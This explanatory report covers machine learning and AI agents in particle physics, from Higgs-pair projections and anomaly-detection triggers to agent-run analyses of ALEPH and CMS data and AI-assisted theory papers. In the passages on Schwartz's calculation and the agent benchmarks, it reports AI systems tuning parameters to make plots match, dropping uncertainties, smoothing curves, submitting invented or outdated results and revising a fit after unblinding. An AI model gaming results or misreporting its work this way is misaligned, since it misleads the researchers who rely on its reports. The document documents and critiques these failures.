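Physicists study pairs of Higgs bosons to measure how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with itself, which bears on whether the universe is stable. Pairs are about 1,000 times rarer than single Higgs bosons. *Physicists combine multiple Higgs boson pair studies* (2024) reports that ATLAS expected only a few thousand pairs from all its collisions between 2015 and 2018. Pairs most often decay into four bottom quarks, which ordinary collisions also produce in large numbers. The decay into two bottom quarks and two photons is much easier to distinguish from other collisions, but it accounts for only 0.3% of pairs, or roughly ten events. With the 2015–2018 data, ATLAS could only rule out pair production rates more than 2.9 times the predicted rate.

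An upgrade of the collider, due to start up around 2030, should produce ten times as many collisions. *Highlights of the HL-LHC physics projections by ATLAS and CMS* (2025) projects that the two experiments will then detect Higgs pairs at more than 7σ. The *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), written for Europe's long-term plan for particle physics, projects that physicists will measure the self-interaction to within 27%, almost twice as precisely as they expected at the time of the previous plan.

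Leney's figure of 20 years is plausible on these numbers. Halving an uncertainty just by running longer requires four times the data. If the upgraded collider runs for ten years, physicists using the older methods would need more than 20 further years to match the new projection. But this assumes that the amount of data is the only limit on precision. The *Physics Briefing Book* attributes the improvement to better detector calibration as well as to analysis methods and jet tagging, and does not isolate the share due to machine learning.

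The example also shows a bottleneck, a step that better algorithms do not speed up and that therefore limits the overall pace of research. Physicists have to wait for the upgraded machine, however good their classifiers are. Theory is another bottleneck, because the *Physics Briefing Book* expects the theoretical prediction to be the largest source of uncertainty in many other Higgs measurements.

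### Continuity since 1987, and no new particle

According to Swissinfo's *Au CERN, l'IA sera le moteur des futures découvertes*, CERN first used machine learning in 1987, to detect faults in an older accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron. The boosted decision trees used in the Higgs search came from earlier experiments, and today's neural networks do many of the same jobs better. This history supports the incremental view of what these programs are, but it is weaker evidence about the size of their effect, since many small improvements can together allow a measurement that nobody thought possible.

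A stronger reason for caution is that the collider has found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson, as Vami (2026) acknowledges in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment*. When ATLAS combined 26 measurements of the Higgs boson, the overall rate came within 1% of the standard model's prediction, with an uncertainty of about 5%. In November 2026 LHCb used machine learning to find evidence, at 3.2σ, for a decay expected about once in ten billion decays. This result also agrees with the theory, according to UA.News' *LHCb finds evidence for ultra-rare B_d decay*.

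In ATLAS data from 2015, physicists working partly with a neural network counted 32,789 events of one kind, about 4,000 more than they expected. *Fizicienii de la CERN ar fi surprins pentru prima dată un fenomen*, a Romanian news report, explains that this 3.5σ excess could be the first sign of instantons, brief changes in the field behind the strong nuclear force. Theorists described instantons about 50 years ago, and even a confirmed signal would not be a new particle. The excess may also be due to inaccurate models of ordinary collisions.

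The lack of new particles counts against Thomson's comparison with proteins, because biologists got structures they had not known, while particle physicists have so far mostly got more precise confirmation of a theory they already had. It does not show that machine learning has failed, since no method can find a particle that does not exist or is too heavy for the collider to make.

### Searches for what no theory predicted

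A classifier trained on simulated Higgs bosons learns to recognise Higgs bosons. If collisions produce something that nobody has thought of, the trigger may discard it before any physicist can look. In anomaly detection, physicists instead train a program on ordinary events and use it to flag events that fit the pattern poorly. One common design, the autoencoder, compresses each event and then reconstructs it. Because it was trained on ordinary events, it reconstructs unusual ones less accurately, so the size of the error serves as an anomaly score.

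CMS runs two such programs, AXOL1TL and CICADA, in the first stage of its trigger. An early version of AXOL1TL had 50 nanoseconds to produce its score, according to *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026). Events that only the anomaly programs select make up less than 1% of what the first stage passes, Vami reports, so the article that SoylentNews reposted is wrong to credit AXOL1TL with the whole decision to keep or discard a collision. In *Should we look elsewhere for new physics?* (November 2026), CMS counted more than 700 million unique events from the two programs, and its physicists are still searching them.

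CMS has also applied five anomaly-detection methods to data it had already stored. Several of them need no simulated signal. Instead, physicists train a classifier to distinguish between two samples of real events, one of which might contain something new. If both contain only background, the classifier should be unable to tell them apart. As a test, the team treated the top quark, discovered in 1995, as unknown. The method recovered it from unlabelled data at more than 10σ, and the team could identify its mass and the three-part pattern of its decay from the flagged events.

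None of the five methods found an excess above 3σ in the search itself. The largest excess was 2.9σ, which is unremarkable when physicists use several methods to look for a bump at many masses. Every method was more sensitive than a general search for a bump in the data, but less sensitive than a search designed for one particular signal. Malone adds that ATLAS published a similar search in 2024, which also found nothing significant.

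Maurizio Pierini, a CERN physicist who helped bring neural networks into the trigger, thinks such methods could change how the field works. He told Swissinfo that particle physics has for decades mainly confirmed or refuted old theories, and that anomaly detection would let physicists observe first and theorise afterwards.

He is right that this question differs from whether a predicted particle exists, but physicists have long looked for unexpected bumps without a theory to guide them. Vami uses a search of that sort as the baseline. Machine learning makes such open searches much more sensitive. CMS could discover one complicated signal even if it occurred at a rate 6.4 times lower than the general search would need. People still set the limits of the search. At CMS, they assumed a heavy particle that decays into two lighter ones, each producing a jet, and they chose the measurements used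 to identify strange events. If a real anomaly turned up, they would have to work out what it was.

### Whether this is researchers' work

Machine learning at the collider mostly does work that no researcher could do. Physicists could once study photographs of the particle tracks in bubble chambers, but Radovic and colleagues note that LHCb now analyses as many events every six seconds as CERN's largest bubble chamber recorded in 11 years. Hand-written programs took over this analysis from physicists long before today's neural networks existed.

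Machine learning has taken over a narrower task from researchers, which is devising and tuning the rules that separate signal from background. This takes skill, and the programs now do it better, so the premise that AI does work that used to need researchers is true of this task. Physicists still choose the process to study, decide how to test the classifier and judge whether an excess is real. The classifiers have made the collider's analyses much more sensitive, but they are weak evidence that AI can do research. AI agents that carry out whole analyses are a more direct test of that.

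## AI agents that carry out a whole physics analysis

An AI agent can attempt every step of a particle-physics analysis, from reading earlier papers to writing the report, whereas a classifier handles one step. Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* that such an analysis usually takes years and can fill most of a doctoral student's time. They gave the work to agents running on Anthropic's Claude and concluded that particle physicists underestimate what such systems can already do.

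Their system, Just Furnish Context, gives the agents roughly what a research group gives a new student: a description of how an analysis proceeds, the conventions of the field, and rules for handing over and reviewing work. The agents analysed public data that physicists had already studied for years. It came from CMS and from ALEPH, a detector at the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP), which occupied the LHC's tunnel until 2000.

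### From a prompt to a report

A run starts with a short prompt that names a measurement and the location of the data. A coordinating agent divides the work into stages and passes each stage to new agents that have no memory of earlier stages and receive only the documents they need.

1. Strategy: an agent surveys two or three published analyses, works out which processes produce signal and background, proposes an event selection and lists the uncertainties to evaluate.
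2. Exploration: the agent checks the quality of the data and ranks the variables it could use.
3. Processing: it writes the code that selects events and estimates the background, then tests the code on simulated samples with a known answer.
4. Expected result: it evaluates the uncertainties and runs the statistical fit on artificial data, sometimes adding a signal of known size to see whether the fit recovers it. Other agents draft the report.
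5. Partial test: it runs the analysis on a random 10% of the real data in which the signal would appear.
6. Approval: the system stops until a physicist approves the work, asks for changes or ends the run.
7. Full result: the agent runs the analysis on all the data.
8. Final report: the agents finish the figures and the text.

Other agents review each stage before the next one begins. One reviewer sees only the prompt and the work, so it judges the work as an outside referee would. Another checks the work against the field's conventions line by line and asks what a competing group would have done better. A third runs programmed checks for impossible values, such as negative event counts or efficiencies above 100%. An arbiter passes the work, sends it back or calls for a human. It is not allowed to downgrade the most serious warnings from the programmed checks.

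This procedure imitates the internal review of a large collaboration, but the reviewers are less independent than human colleagues. The agents that did the work, the reviewers and the arbiter all ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a gap in its knowledge of physics could cause all of them to miss the same mistake.

### Why physicists hide the signal

Anyone analysing collider data has to choose which events to keep, how to estimate the background and which uncertainties to include. Usually several options are defensible, and the result depends on which ones are chosen. Physicists who can see the result while they choose may look hard for mistakes when it seems odd and stop looking when it seems right, which pulls results towards what they expected.

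They may also settle on whichever selection makes a chance excess look largest. A single test on pure background has a 2.3% chance of showing an excess of 2σ or more. With 20 independent selections, the chance that at least one does is about 37%. Real variants of an analysis share most of their events, so trying 20 of them raises the chance by less.

To prevent this, physicists use blinding. They hide the data in the signal region, where the signal should appear, and develop the method on simulations and on control regions, which are samples of real events with little or no signal. They unblind, or look at the hidden data, only once the method is settled. The 10% test in Just Furnish Context can expose a failed fit or a badly wrong background estimate, but a sample that small reveals little about the final answer.

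In this system, blinding depends on a standing instruction to the agents not to open the signal data before a human approves. This is a weak safeguard, because Moreno and colleagues also report that agents tend to ignore instructions buried in a long context. Blinding also hides only the data, not published results, and the prompt for the Higgs measurement cited the CMS paper that reports the published value.

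### Nine results and their uncertainties

Moreno and colleagues compared nine of the agents' numbers with published ones. They divided each difference by the combined uncertainty, √(σ₁² + σ₂²), where σ₁ is the agents' uncertainty and σ₂ is the published one. The fourth column below shows the agents' uncertainty divided by the published one.

| Quantity | Published | Agents | Ratio of uncertainties | Difference |
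|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z boson mass (GeV) | 91.1885 ± 0.0031 | 91.1638 ± 0.0402 | 13 | −0.6σ |
| Z boson width (GeV) | 2.4951 ± 0.0043 | 2.4508 ± 0.0124 | 2.9 | −3.4σ |
| Peak rate of Z decays to quarks (nb) | 41.559 ± 0.058 | 42.47 ± 0.69 | 12 | +1.3σ |
| Number of light neutrino types | 2.984 ± 0.008 | 2.864 ± 0.171 | 21 | −0.7σ |
| Bottom-quark share of those decays | 0.2158 ± 0.0014 | 0.2142 ± 0.0228 | 16 | −0.1σ |
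| Forward–backward asymmetry of bottom quarks | 0.0927 ± 0.0052 | 0.0703 ± 0.0253 | 4.9 | −0.9σ |
| Weak mixing angle (sin²θ) | 0.2330 ± 0.0009 | 0.2369 ± 0.0047 | 5.2 | +0.8σ |
| Strength of the strong force | 0.1180 ± 0.0009 | 0.1064 ± 0.0198 | 22 | −0.6σ |
| Higgs signal strength | 1.01 ± 0.41 | 1.20 ± 1.13 | 2.8 | +0.2σ |

Eight of the nine values are within two standard deviations of the published value. The ninth, the width of the Z boson (the spread in its mass that results from its very short life), is 3.4 standard deviations below the published value.

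The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the agents' uncertainties are about 3 to 22 times the published ones. Their Z mass differs from ALEPH's by eight times ALEPH's uncertainty, and it counts as a match only because the agents' uncertainty is 13 times as large as ALEPH's. A wide uncertainty is appropriate when the data or the method is weak, but it makes agreement a poor test of whether the analysis was right. Of the eight results from ALEPH data, only the width disagrees with the published value, and it has the smallest uncertainty relative to the published one.

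Part of the imprecision comes from the data. Public releases often contain only some of the collisions and lack calibrations the original teams had, such as the precise measurement of LEP's collision rate.

Each run took about 10 hours, including waits for usage limits to reset, on a subscription that costs about $200 a month. That is very little time and money for a complete first draft of an analysis, even for agents that started from prepared data and could copy methods from earlier papers.

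### The Higgs result that changed after unblinding

The Higgs measurement shows most clearly what an expert still has to check. The aim was to measure the signal strength, which is the observed rate of Higgs bosons decaying to two tau leptons divided by the rate that the standard model predicts. A value of 1 matches the prediction, and 0 means no such decays.

The prompt for this analysis contained several expert decisions, although Moreno and colleagues describe their prompts as giving only the goal and the location of the data. It included instructions to put events with the jets typical of one kind of Higgs production in a separate category, to estimate one background from the data, and to assign an uncertainty of 10–15% to the background from Z bosons. The agents selected 27,240 events from CMS's 2012 data, sorted them into three categories and trained boosted decision trees on 15 features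 of each event to separate Higgs bosons from background.

The first fit to the unblinded data gave a signal strength of 0.34 ± 1.20. This result was caused by an assumption about pairs of top quarks, which can look like the signal. The agents had taken the number of these pairs from simulation and given it an uncertainty of 35%, with no particular justification. They had also measured the top-quark background in a control region of events containing a bottom-quark jet, which top quarks usually produce, but had not used that measurement in the fit.

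When they connected it, the fit reduced the top-quark background to 0.65 ± 0.08 of the simulated amount. This meant that more of the observed events could have come from Higgs bosons, and the signal strength rose to 1.20 ± 1.13.

The agents were right to replace a guess with a measurement, and they found this correction without help. But they made it after seeing the result, and it moved the result towards the expected value, which is what blinding is meant to prevent. If the first fit had given 1.2, the arbitrary assumption might have stayed. If the run followed the system's own rules, the reviewer agents and the physicist who approved the unblinding had already let that assumption through.

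Comparing the result with the published value would not have exposed the problem either. The first result, 0.34 ± 1.20, is about half a standard deviation from the published 1.01 ± 0.41, so the flawed fit and the corrected one both agree with that value. Someone had to ask where the estimate of the top-quark background came from, and Moreno and colleagues say this is what a human reviewer should check.

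The agents also used a faulty test of how well the model described the data. It made every fit look nearly perfect, with a p-value of about 0.99. They later replaced it with a standard test, which gave 0.065, a narrow pass. CMS's own statistical software then reproduced the corrected fit almost exactly. This is good evidence that the calculation is right, but both programs used the same model of the signal and background, so any wrong assumption in the model would affect both results.

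Even the final result could not establish that Higgs bosons decay to taus, because it is only about 1.15 standard deviations from zero. In their letter about it, the agents wrongly attributed the low precision to the use of a single type of decay and part of the 2012 data, and ruled out the method as the cause. CMS achieved an uncertainty of ±0.41 with the same type of decay. Moreno and colleagues also estimate that with data, simulations and systematic uncertainties as good as CMS's, the agents' uncertainty would still be 0.65, and they attribute the remaining gap to the method and design of the analysis.

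Moreno and colleagues repeated the Higgs run once with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and once with one based on Claude Fable 5. The GPT-5.5 agent's result was near or somewhat above the prediction. The Fable agent got a negative signal strength, which can happen when the data fall below the expected background, but it was still within roughly one standard deviation of the predicted value of 1. One run per model is too few to tell how much of this variation comes from the models and how much from chance.

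### A candidate first measurement

One of the ALEPH analyses produced a result with no published counterpart, a map of the radiation inside jets called the Lund jet plane. A jet forms when a quark leaves a collision and radiates more particles. Physicists can reconstruct this radiation by grouping the jet's particles and then undoing the grouping one step at a time. At each step a lower-energy branch splits off, and they plot its angle and sideways momentum relative to the rest. The density of points on the map shows how often each kind of splitting occurs.

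ALICE, ATLAS and CMS have measured this density in proton collisions, where debris from the rest of the protons contaminates part of the map. Electron–positron collisions have no such debris. The agents used about 1.3 million events that ALEPH recorded in 1994 and found an average of 4.75 ± 0.22 splittings in each half of an event. The density was 9–18% higher than modern simulation programs predict.

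In the first draft, the agents claimed that the data excluded the simulation programs with high significance. The reviewer agents traced this claim to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties that vary together, and the final version excludes none of the programs.

Moreno and colleagues believe this is the first new measurement in particle physics that an AI agent has made autonomously. They call it a candidate because there is no earlier value to compare it with. Only one full simulation exists, so the agents also could not repeat the correction for detector effects with a second one and had to estimate the resulting uncertainty indirectly.

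The physicists supplied the idea for the measurement. In their prompt, they specified the quantity, the grouping algorithm and the coordinates of the map, and told the agents that nobody had measured this before in electron–positron collisions. So the result is new, but the method was already established.

### What the agents still get wrong

Moreno and colleagues argue that most systems for physics restrict agents too tightly, by giving them a fixed sequence of steps and asking only for the code. They say that an expert who skims their agents' reports typically can't tell them from a junior graduate student's.

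Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that agents can bias a measurement in ways that are hard to notice or leave out an uncertainty that an experienced physicist would include. The agents are good at repeating strategies from the literature but unreliable when a problem needs a new technique. They also produced some figures that made no sense. The researchers warn that a convincing analysis with a hidden mistake may do more harm than no analysis, because people will trust it.

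They consider the agents' most characteristic fault to be diagnosing problems without repairing them. For example, the agents traced the low value of the Z width in their own report to an imperfect correction at collision energies away from the peak, where the measurement is most sensitive to the width, but they left the wrong value in place. Some repairs would have required another study as large as the original, and the system had no way to make the agents carry one out.

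Moreno and colleagues are right that physicists underestimate agents if they think agents can only help with isolated pieces of code. Their evidence that the results are reliable is much weaker. They say they did not vet every analysis to the standard of their own published work, and a cursory reading is likely to miss a subtle error.

### How much a physicist adds

In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) kept physicists involved throughout. They used Claude and OpenAI's Codex on the same 1994 ALEPH data to measure thrust, which describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along one axis. The physicists wrote no analysis code by hand. They gave the agents the published ALEPH measurement, earlier analysis programs and internal notes, then supervised them much as they would a graduate student.

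The physicists had to approve the event selection, the settings used to correct for detector effects, the way uncertainties were combined, the figures and the interpretation. At one check they noticed too many particles in one direction and traced the excess to a region of the detector before letting the work continue. In Just Furnish Context, reviewer agents would have had to catch a problem like this before the single human approval.

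Faroughy, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Collider-Bench*, measured what such supervision adds. They set agents ten tasks based on four CMS searches for hypothetical particles. For each task, an agent had to read the paper, simulate the particle with public software, apply CMS's selection and predict how many events would appear in each range of a measured quantity. The papers leave out details that CMS holds internally, so the agents had to fill the gaps by physical reasoning. Faroughy and colleagues scored the predictions by their relative error:

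d = √(Σ(ŷ − y)² / Σy²)

Here ŷ is the predicted number of events in each range and y is the reference number. A perfect answer scores 0, and an answer of all zeros scores 1.

For comparison, a physicist did the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote most of the code while the physicist directed the steps and judged whether the results made sense. Their worst error was 0.33, so Faroughy and colleagues set that as the pass mark. They ran each agent three times on each task. GPT-5.5 had an average error below the pass mark on three of the ten tasks, and Opus 4.7 working alone did so on two. No agent reliably matched the physicist working with Opus 4.7.

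The agents most often went wrong when calculating the total number of events, which is a product of four factors:

events = amount of data × production rate × decay probability × fraction that passes the selection

The agents often applied the selection well but used the wrong production rate or combined the factors inconsistently. On one task, Opus 4.7 had an average error of 0.07 for the shape of the distribution but 1.43 for the full prediction, which is worse than submitting zeros. In another run, it found that the simulation was treating an invisible particle as visible and corrected the code, but it submitted its answer before the corrected simulation had finished, using numbers from the faulty version. Moreno and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which agents recognise a fault but let it through.

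Another AI model checked 364 runs for invented results and flagged 6%, mostly runs by smaller models. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 almost always submitted numbers that came from a real simulation, so a physicist checking their results would mainly be looking for mistakes rather than invented results.

Collider-Bench is better evidence about reliability than the Just Furnish Context results because it has repeated runs and hidden reference values. Its tasks are narrower, since the agents work only with simulated signals and do not have to estimate backgrounds or analyse real data. It tested models from spring 2026, and newer ones may do better. Still, it compared the same model working with and without a physicist, and showed that expert judgement made a large difference even when AI wrote most of the code.

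Gao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics*, had a closely supervised agent repeat a simulation study for the CEPC, a proposed electron–positron collider. The study concerned a Bell observable, a measure of whether two Z bosons are more strongly correlated than a classical theory would allow. The agent's four values came within 2% of the published ones. The researchers had told it not to use the published numbers as targets, but nothing technical stopped it from looking them up. The four values also come from overlapping sets of events, so they are not four independent successes.

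The researchers then asked the agent why the simulated detector changed the observable, a question with no published answer. The agent checked the reconstruction step by step and found that the largest contribution came from the rule that rejects muons with too much other activity nearby. It first tried to explain the effect through nearby jets, but dropped that explanation when a check showed that the jet data included the muon itself. Answering such a question is closer to research than reproducing a known number, although the shift was only a little over two standard deviations in the main sample.

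Gao and colleagues make no claim about how much time the agent saved, because they did not record how long the people worked. That caution is justified, because we can't tell whether a 10-hour run saved a physicist 10 hours, or several years, without knowing how long it took to write the instructions, check the results and fix the mistakes. They propose measuring human time directly in future tests.

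### Agents inside running experiments

BESIII, an experiment at an electron–positron collider in Beijing, has its own agent system. *DrSai* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports using it to measure how often the J/ψ particle, a charm quark bound to its antiquark, decays in each of ten ways. The system divides each measurement into 12 tasks, from preparing the data to calculating the result. Experts set the key parameters and designed the analysis code that the agents call, so the agents have much less freedom than those in *Just Furnish Context*.

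DrSai's ten results agreed well with the right answers, which the researchers knew because they had used simulated collisions. The simulation had about 108 million events, as many as BESIII's 2009 data, and the agents worked in the experiment's computing system. But simulated data are an easier test than real data, which can contain detector faults and backgrounds that the simulation lacks. DrSai also doesn't yet handle backgrounds that peak in the same place as the signal.

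He and colleagues tested eight language models and found that most failures occurred when the agents called the analysis software, for example with parameters in the wrong form. Several models completed most tasks almost every time if they could retry. Some more advanced models did worse on this routine work because they reasoned for too many steps. Automation is attractive for BESIII because it repeats similar analyses at many collision energies, and He and colleagues say that its use in real analyses is under way.

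Menzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) list 31 agent systems for particle physics in *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics*, including Archi, which helps run the CMS experiment. They observe that most such systems are self-contained demonstrations whose parts other groups cannot easily reuse. When agents write new code for each analysis, physicists have to verify it each time, and often they have no easy way to check the answer.

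## What physicists make of AI in their field

Theoretical physics consists mostly of calculation and argument, which an AI system can attempt without new experiments. In 2026 physicists obtained several new theoretical results by using language models for much of the technical work. People chose the problem each time, but the division of the remaining work varied widely, as did the quality of the checks. Several of these physicists worked for the company whose model they used, so the opinions of outsiders matter more than usual.

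### A formula for gluons

Gluons carry the strong force, which binds quarks together. To predict what happens when gluons collide, physicists calculate scattering amplitudes, complex numbers that give the probability of each outcome. Every gluon has a plus or minus helicity, which describes its spin relative to its direction of motion. Physicists had long presumed that if one gluon has minus helicity and all the others have plus helicity, the leading contribution to the amplitude is zero.

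The usual argument that the amplitude is zero relies on counting vectors. Each of the n gluons has a polarization vector, and to get a number, physicists must pair each of these with another vector. They can normally describe the gluons so that pairing any two polarization vectors gives zero. Each polarization vector must then be paired with a momentum, but at most n − 2 momenta are available, so the amplitude is zero. Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues (2026), in *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero*, identify an exception. When the gluons have a special alignment, which they call half-collinear, that description would involve dividing by zero, and the amplitude can be nonzero.

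The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three to six gluons, but the formula for six already had 32 terms, and they couldn't find the general pattern. GPT-5.2 Pro, one of OpenAI's public models, simplified the formulas in a special case and guessed one for any number of gluons. In that case the sum reduces to a single product, which always equals 1, −1 or 0. An unreleased OpenAI model proved the guess after running for 12 hours, and the team spent a week checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper, according to Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026). The team confirmed that the formula satisfies a standard recursion, which builds amplitudes for many gluons out of smaller ones, and that it behaves correctly as one gluon's energy approaches zero.

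Alex Lupsasca, a team member who works at OpenAI, called this the first significant discovery in theoretical physics by an AI. That is generous, because the model generalised from cases people had already found. 4gravitons' *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You’d Like* (2026) complains that the paper makes the AI's share hard to judge, since readers had to consult the press release to learn who found which formulas. Andrew Strominger of Harvard, who chose the problem, couldn't say whether the team would have found the trick the next day or never.

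No collider can observe these amplitudes, because the special alignment requires either complex momenta or Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains that outside this alignment, the amplitudes for more than three gluons vanish, as physicists had thought. The result concerns the structure of the theory, where its role is still unclear.

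### A graduate student's project in two weeks

Matthew Schwartz, a particle theorist at Harvard, tried something closer to ordinary research. He supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through an entire calculation, published as Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*. The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. Physicists compute it from three numbers, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃, which add up to 1 and measure how the momentum is spread over three perpendicular axes:

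C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

If all the particles fly along one line, one λ is 1, the others are 0, and C is 0. If they fly out evenly in all directions, each λ is 1/3 and C is 1. Three particles always fly out in a plane, so one λ is 0 and C is at most 3 × ½ × ½ = 3/4. Only collisions that produce four or more particles can exceed 3/4. Just above 3/4, the usual method of successive corrections breaks down because the next correction grows without limit. Physicists fix this by adding up the largest parts of the corrections at every order.

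Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. In *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, he says he gave Claude only text instructions and never edited a file. Claude produced a professional-looking draft in three days. When he read the draft closely, he found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match, dropped an uncertainty on the grounds that it was too large, and smoothed a curve to make it look better.

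The formula that everything else depended on was also wrong, because Claude had carried it over from a different physical system. Schwartz missed the error at first and needed hours to be sure of it. He then told Claude to derive one ingredient from first principles, and Claude corrected the formula. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations, but in a few places all three models missed the same terms. A physicist who could not have done the calculation alone would probably have published the wrong formula.

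Even so, the paper took two weeks. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, which implies a speed-up of six to eleven times. His own figure of ten is near the top of that range, and the comparison relies on a guess, since he never did the work without AI. The gain is still large, and he considers the calculation a real contribution to the field.

### The standard model on a lattice

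Experiments have confirmed the standard model in great detail, but physicists have never had a complete definition of it. Their usual calculations are approximations that work when forces are weak. To define a theory without approximating, they can replace continuous spacetime with a grid of points, called a lattice. This works well for the strong force, but the weak force acts differently on left-handed and right-handed particles. A simple lattice version of a theory with this asymmetry produces unwanted extra copies of each particle.

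Physicists later found a way to remove the copies, but it left a phase undetermined. A phase is an angle that multiplies the contribution of the matter particles, and physicists have to choose it consistently for every configuration of the force fields. Martin Lüscher found a consistent choice in the 1990s for the simplest kind of force. *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) extended the method to a class of theories that includes the standard model.

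His idea was to compare each lattice with a finer one. Take the force fields through a series of changes that ends where it began. The states of the matter particles come back multiplied by a phase, T₀ on the original lattice, T₁ on the next finer one, and so on. Each comparison yields the ratio of two neighbouring phases, and in the product everything in between cancels:

(T₀/T₁) × (T₁/T₂) × … × (Tₙ₋₁/Tₙ) = T₀/Tₙ

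Craig shows that Tₙ approaches 1 as the lattice becomes finer, so combining the comparisons gives T₀, the phase he needs. The underlying sum converges because the contributions of different particles cancel, and the same cancellation keeps the standard model consistent.

Craig, who was spending a year at OpenAI, proposed the strategy and refined it with outside experts and the company's GPT-6 Astra. He calls Astra "essential" and says it led the proof. He checked the result by having Astra translate the mathematical statements into Lean, the language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and they passed. The team also checked it by building a two-dimensional version and by deriving the same result by a different route. The Lean check has a weak point because AI agents, not people, reviewed whether the formal statements matched those in the paper.

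The best outside evidence came a month later from Edward Witten, a leading theoretical physicist. In *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions*, Witten (2026) accepts that Craig overcame the difficulties and gives a variant that another physicist, Hsu, found independently. He fills in the gaps between lattice points with a smooth force field and leaves the matter particles in continuous spacetime, where their contribution was already well defined. This variant does not depend on Astra's long proof, but it has little practical use so far because standard lattice simulations treat each configuration's contribution as a probability, and here those contributions are not positive numbers.

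Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician who often criticizes claims in fundamental physics, observes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that, as far as he knew, Craig had never written about lattice theory before. He adds that Astra filled the role of a mathematician collaborator. Schwartz could catch Claude's mistakes because he was working in his own specialty, whereas Craig relied more on formal checks and on two lattice experts, Maarten Golterman and Yigal Shamir, whose questions he also describes as essential.

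### How much of the work will pass to machines

Schwartz expects machines to take over most of the field. *Is 'vibe physics' the future?* (Chua, 2026) reports that his slide at a meeting of the American Physical Society in March read, "AI will keep getting better and better at physics. We will not." He judged that models had reached the level of a second-year graduate student in December 2025, and extrapolated that they would match a finished PhD or a postdoctoral researcher around March 2027. He imagines that in about ten years theoretical physics might survive as French literature does, for people who enjoy thinking that way. He advises students to consider experiments, which still require manual work such as tightening a steel flange by feel inside a vacuum chamber.

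A test from October supports him on technical work. Physicists wrote 50 unpublished research problems, each of which they thought would take a leading expert nearly a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46, according to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), a Russian news report. The physicists first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in their own solutions. But the problems called for known methods and had definite answers, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can find a question worth asking.

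Schwartz calls that missing ability taste, a sense of which directions will lead somewhere. In a *Nature* commentary, *How AI is reshaping discovery in maths and physics*, Burtsev, He and colleagues (2026) agree that AI lacks taste, which for them includes a sense of where questions come from. Their example is Einstein, who arrived at special relativity after noticing that mechanics and electromagnetic theory treated light in contradictory ways. Schwartz finds language models "profoundly creative", but Burtsev and colleagues, one of whom works at Google DeepMind, hold that people still make the decisive creative leaps. They see AI as an aid that extends human thought as the telescope extended sight.

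None of the results above refutes their view, since no model invented a new physical concept. But their comparison of AI to a telescope fits Craig's paper poorly, because AI led the proof in that paper. Admir Greljo, a theorist at the University of Basel who spoke to Malone, also calls AI a tool and not a competitor. This is a judgement about the near future, because he sees no fundamental reason why fully autonomous systems could not eventually do science.

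Sarah Demers, who chairs the physics department at Yale, sees both help and harm in AI. She works on Mu2e, an experiment near Chicago that will look for muons turning directly into electrons. Its operators must choose the strength and timing of the magnetic fields and the position of the target, and she calls AI's help with such tuning "a godsend" in Quanta Magazine's *In an Age of AI, a Physicist Seeks What Endures* (2026). But she has never typed anything into ChatGPT or Claude, because companies train language models on other people's writing, probably including hers, without proper credit. Her objection is to how companies make the models, so it would still apply if the models improved. Demers is leading the American Physical Society's work on a policy statement about AI.

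Training is another concern. Wrishik Naskar, a postdoctoral researcher at the DESY laboratory in Germany, told Malone that many people now take a problem to ChatGPT before they take it to a supervisor. Schwartz is glad to delegate routine work, though he grants that students learn largely by doing it. In his own experiment, he spotted the wrong formula because he had spent decades on similar calculations. A student who hands them all to Claude may never acquire the judgement needed to supervise it.

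### Predictions without explanations

Malone asks whether AI will produce discoveries that nobody understands. This is a worry because physics aims to explain nature as well as predict it. A program that gave correct answers for reasons no one could follow might be very useful, but on this view its output would not yet be physics.

The ATLAS experiment's 2024 anomaly search found nothing significant. If its program had flagged an excess of unusual collisions, physicists might not have been able to say exactly why it picked them. They could still have repeated the search on new data, and the rival experiment CMS could have looked for the same effect. David Sutherland, a theorist at the University of Glasgow, considers such reproducibility more important than being able to interpret the program. He is right if the question is only whether the effect exists.

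Physicists would then have a real effect and no idea what caused it, which has happened before. For decades, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, but nobody could explain why until Einstein did. The unexplained measurement was part of physics, but physicists regarded it as a problem to solve. An opaque program can supply more such problems without making explanation less important to physics, as long as people still look for the cause.

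Worry is more justified when an answer is useful even without an explanation. Malone describes A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose team reported making 41 new materials in 17 days. A manufacturer could use such a material without knowing why the program chose it, and might never pay anyone to find out.

One reply is that physicists have always used methods before they understood them. Richard Feynman's path integral describes a quantum process by adding up every way it could happen. Burtsev and colleagues point out that mathematicians have never fully defined this sum, although it shaped modern physics. The standard model also had no complete definition when experiments confirmed it. These examples show that physics can go without mathematical rigour for a long time, but physicists could still say what Feynman's sum represented and why it should give the right answer. The examples therefore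 don't show that physics can do without explanation.

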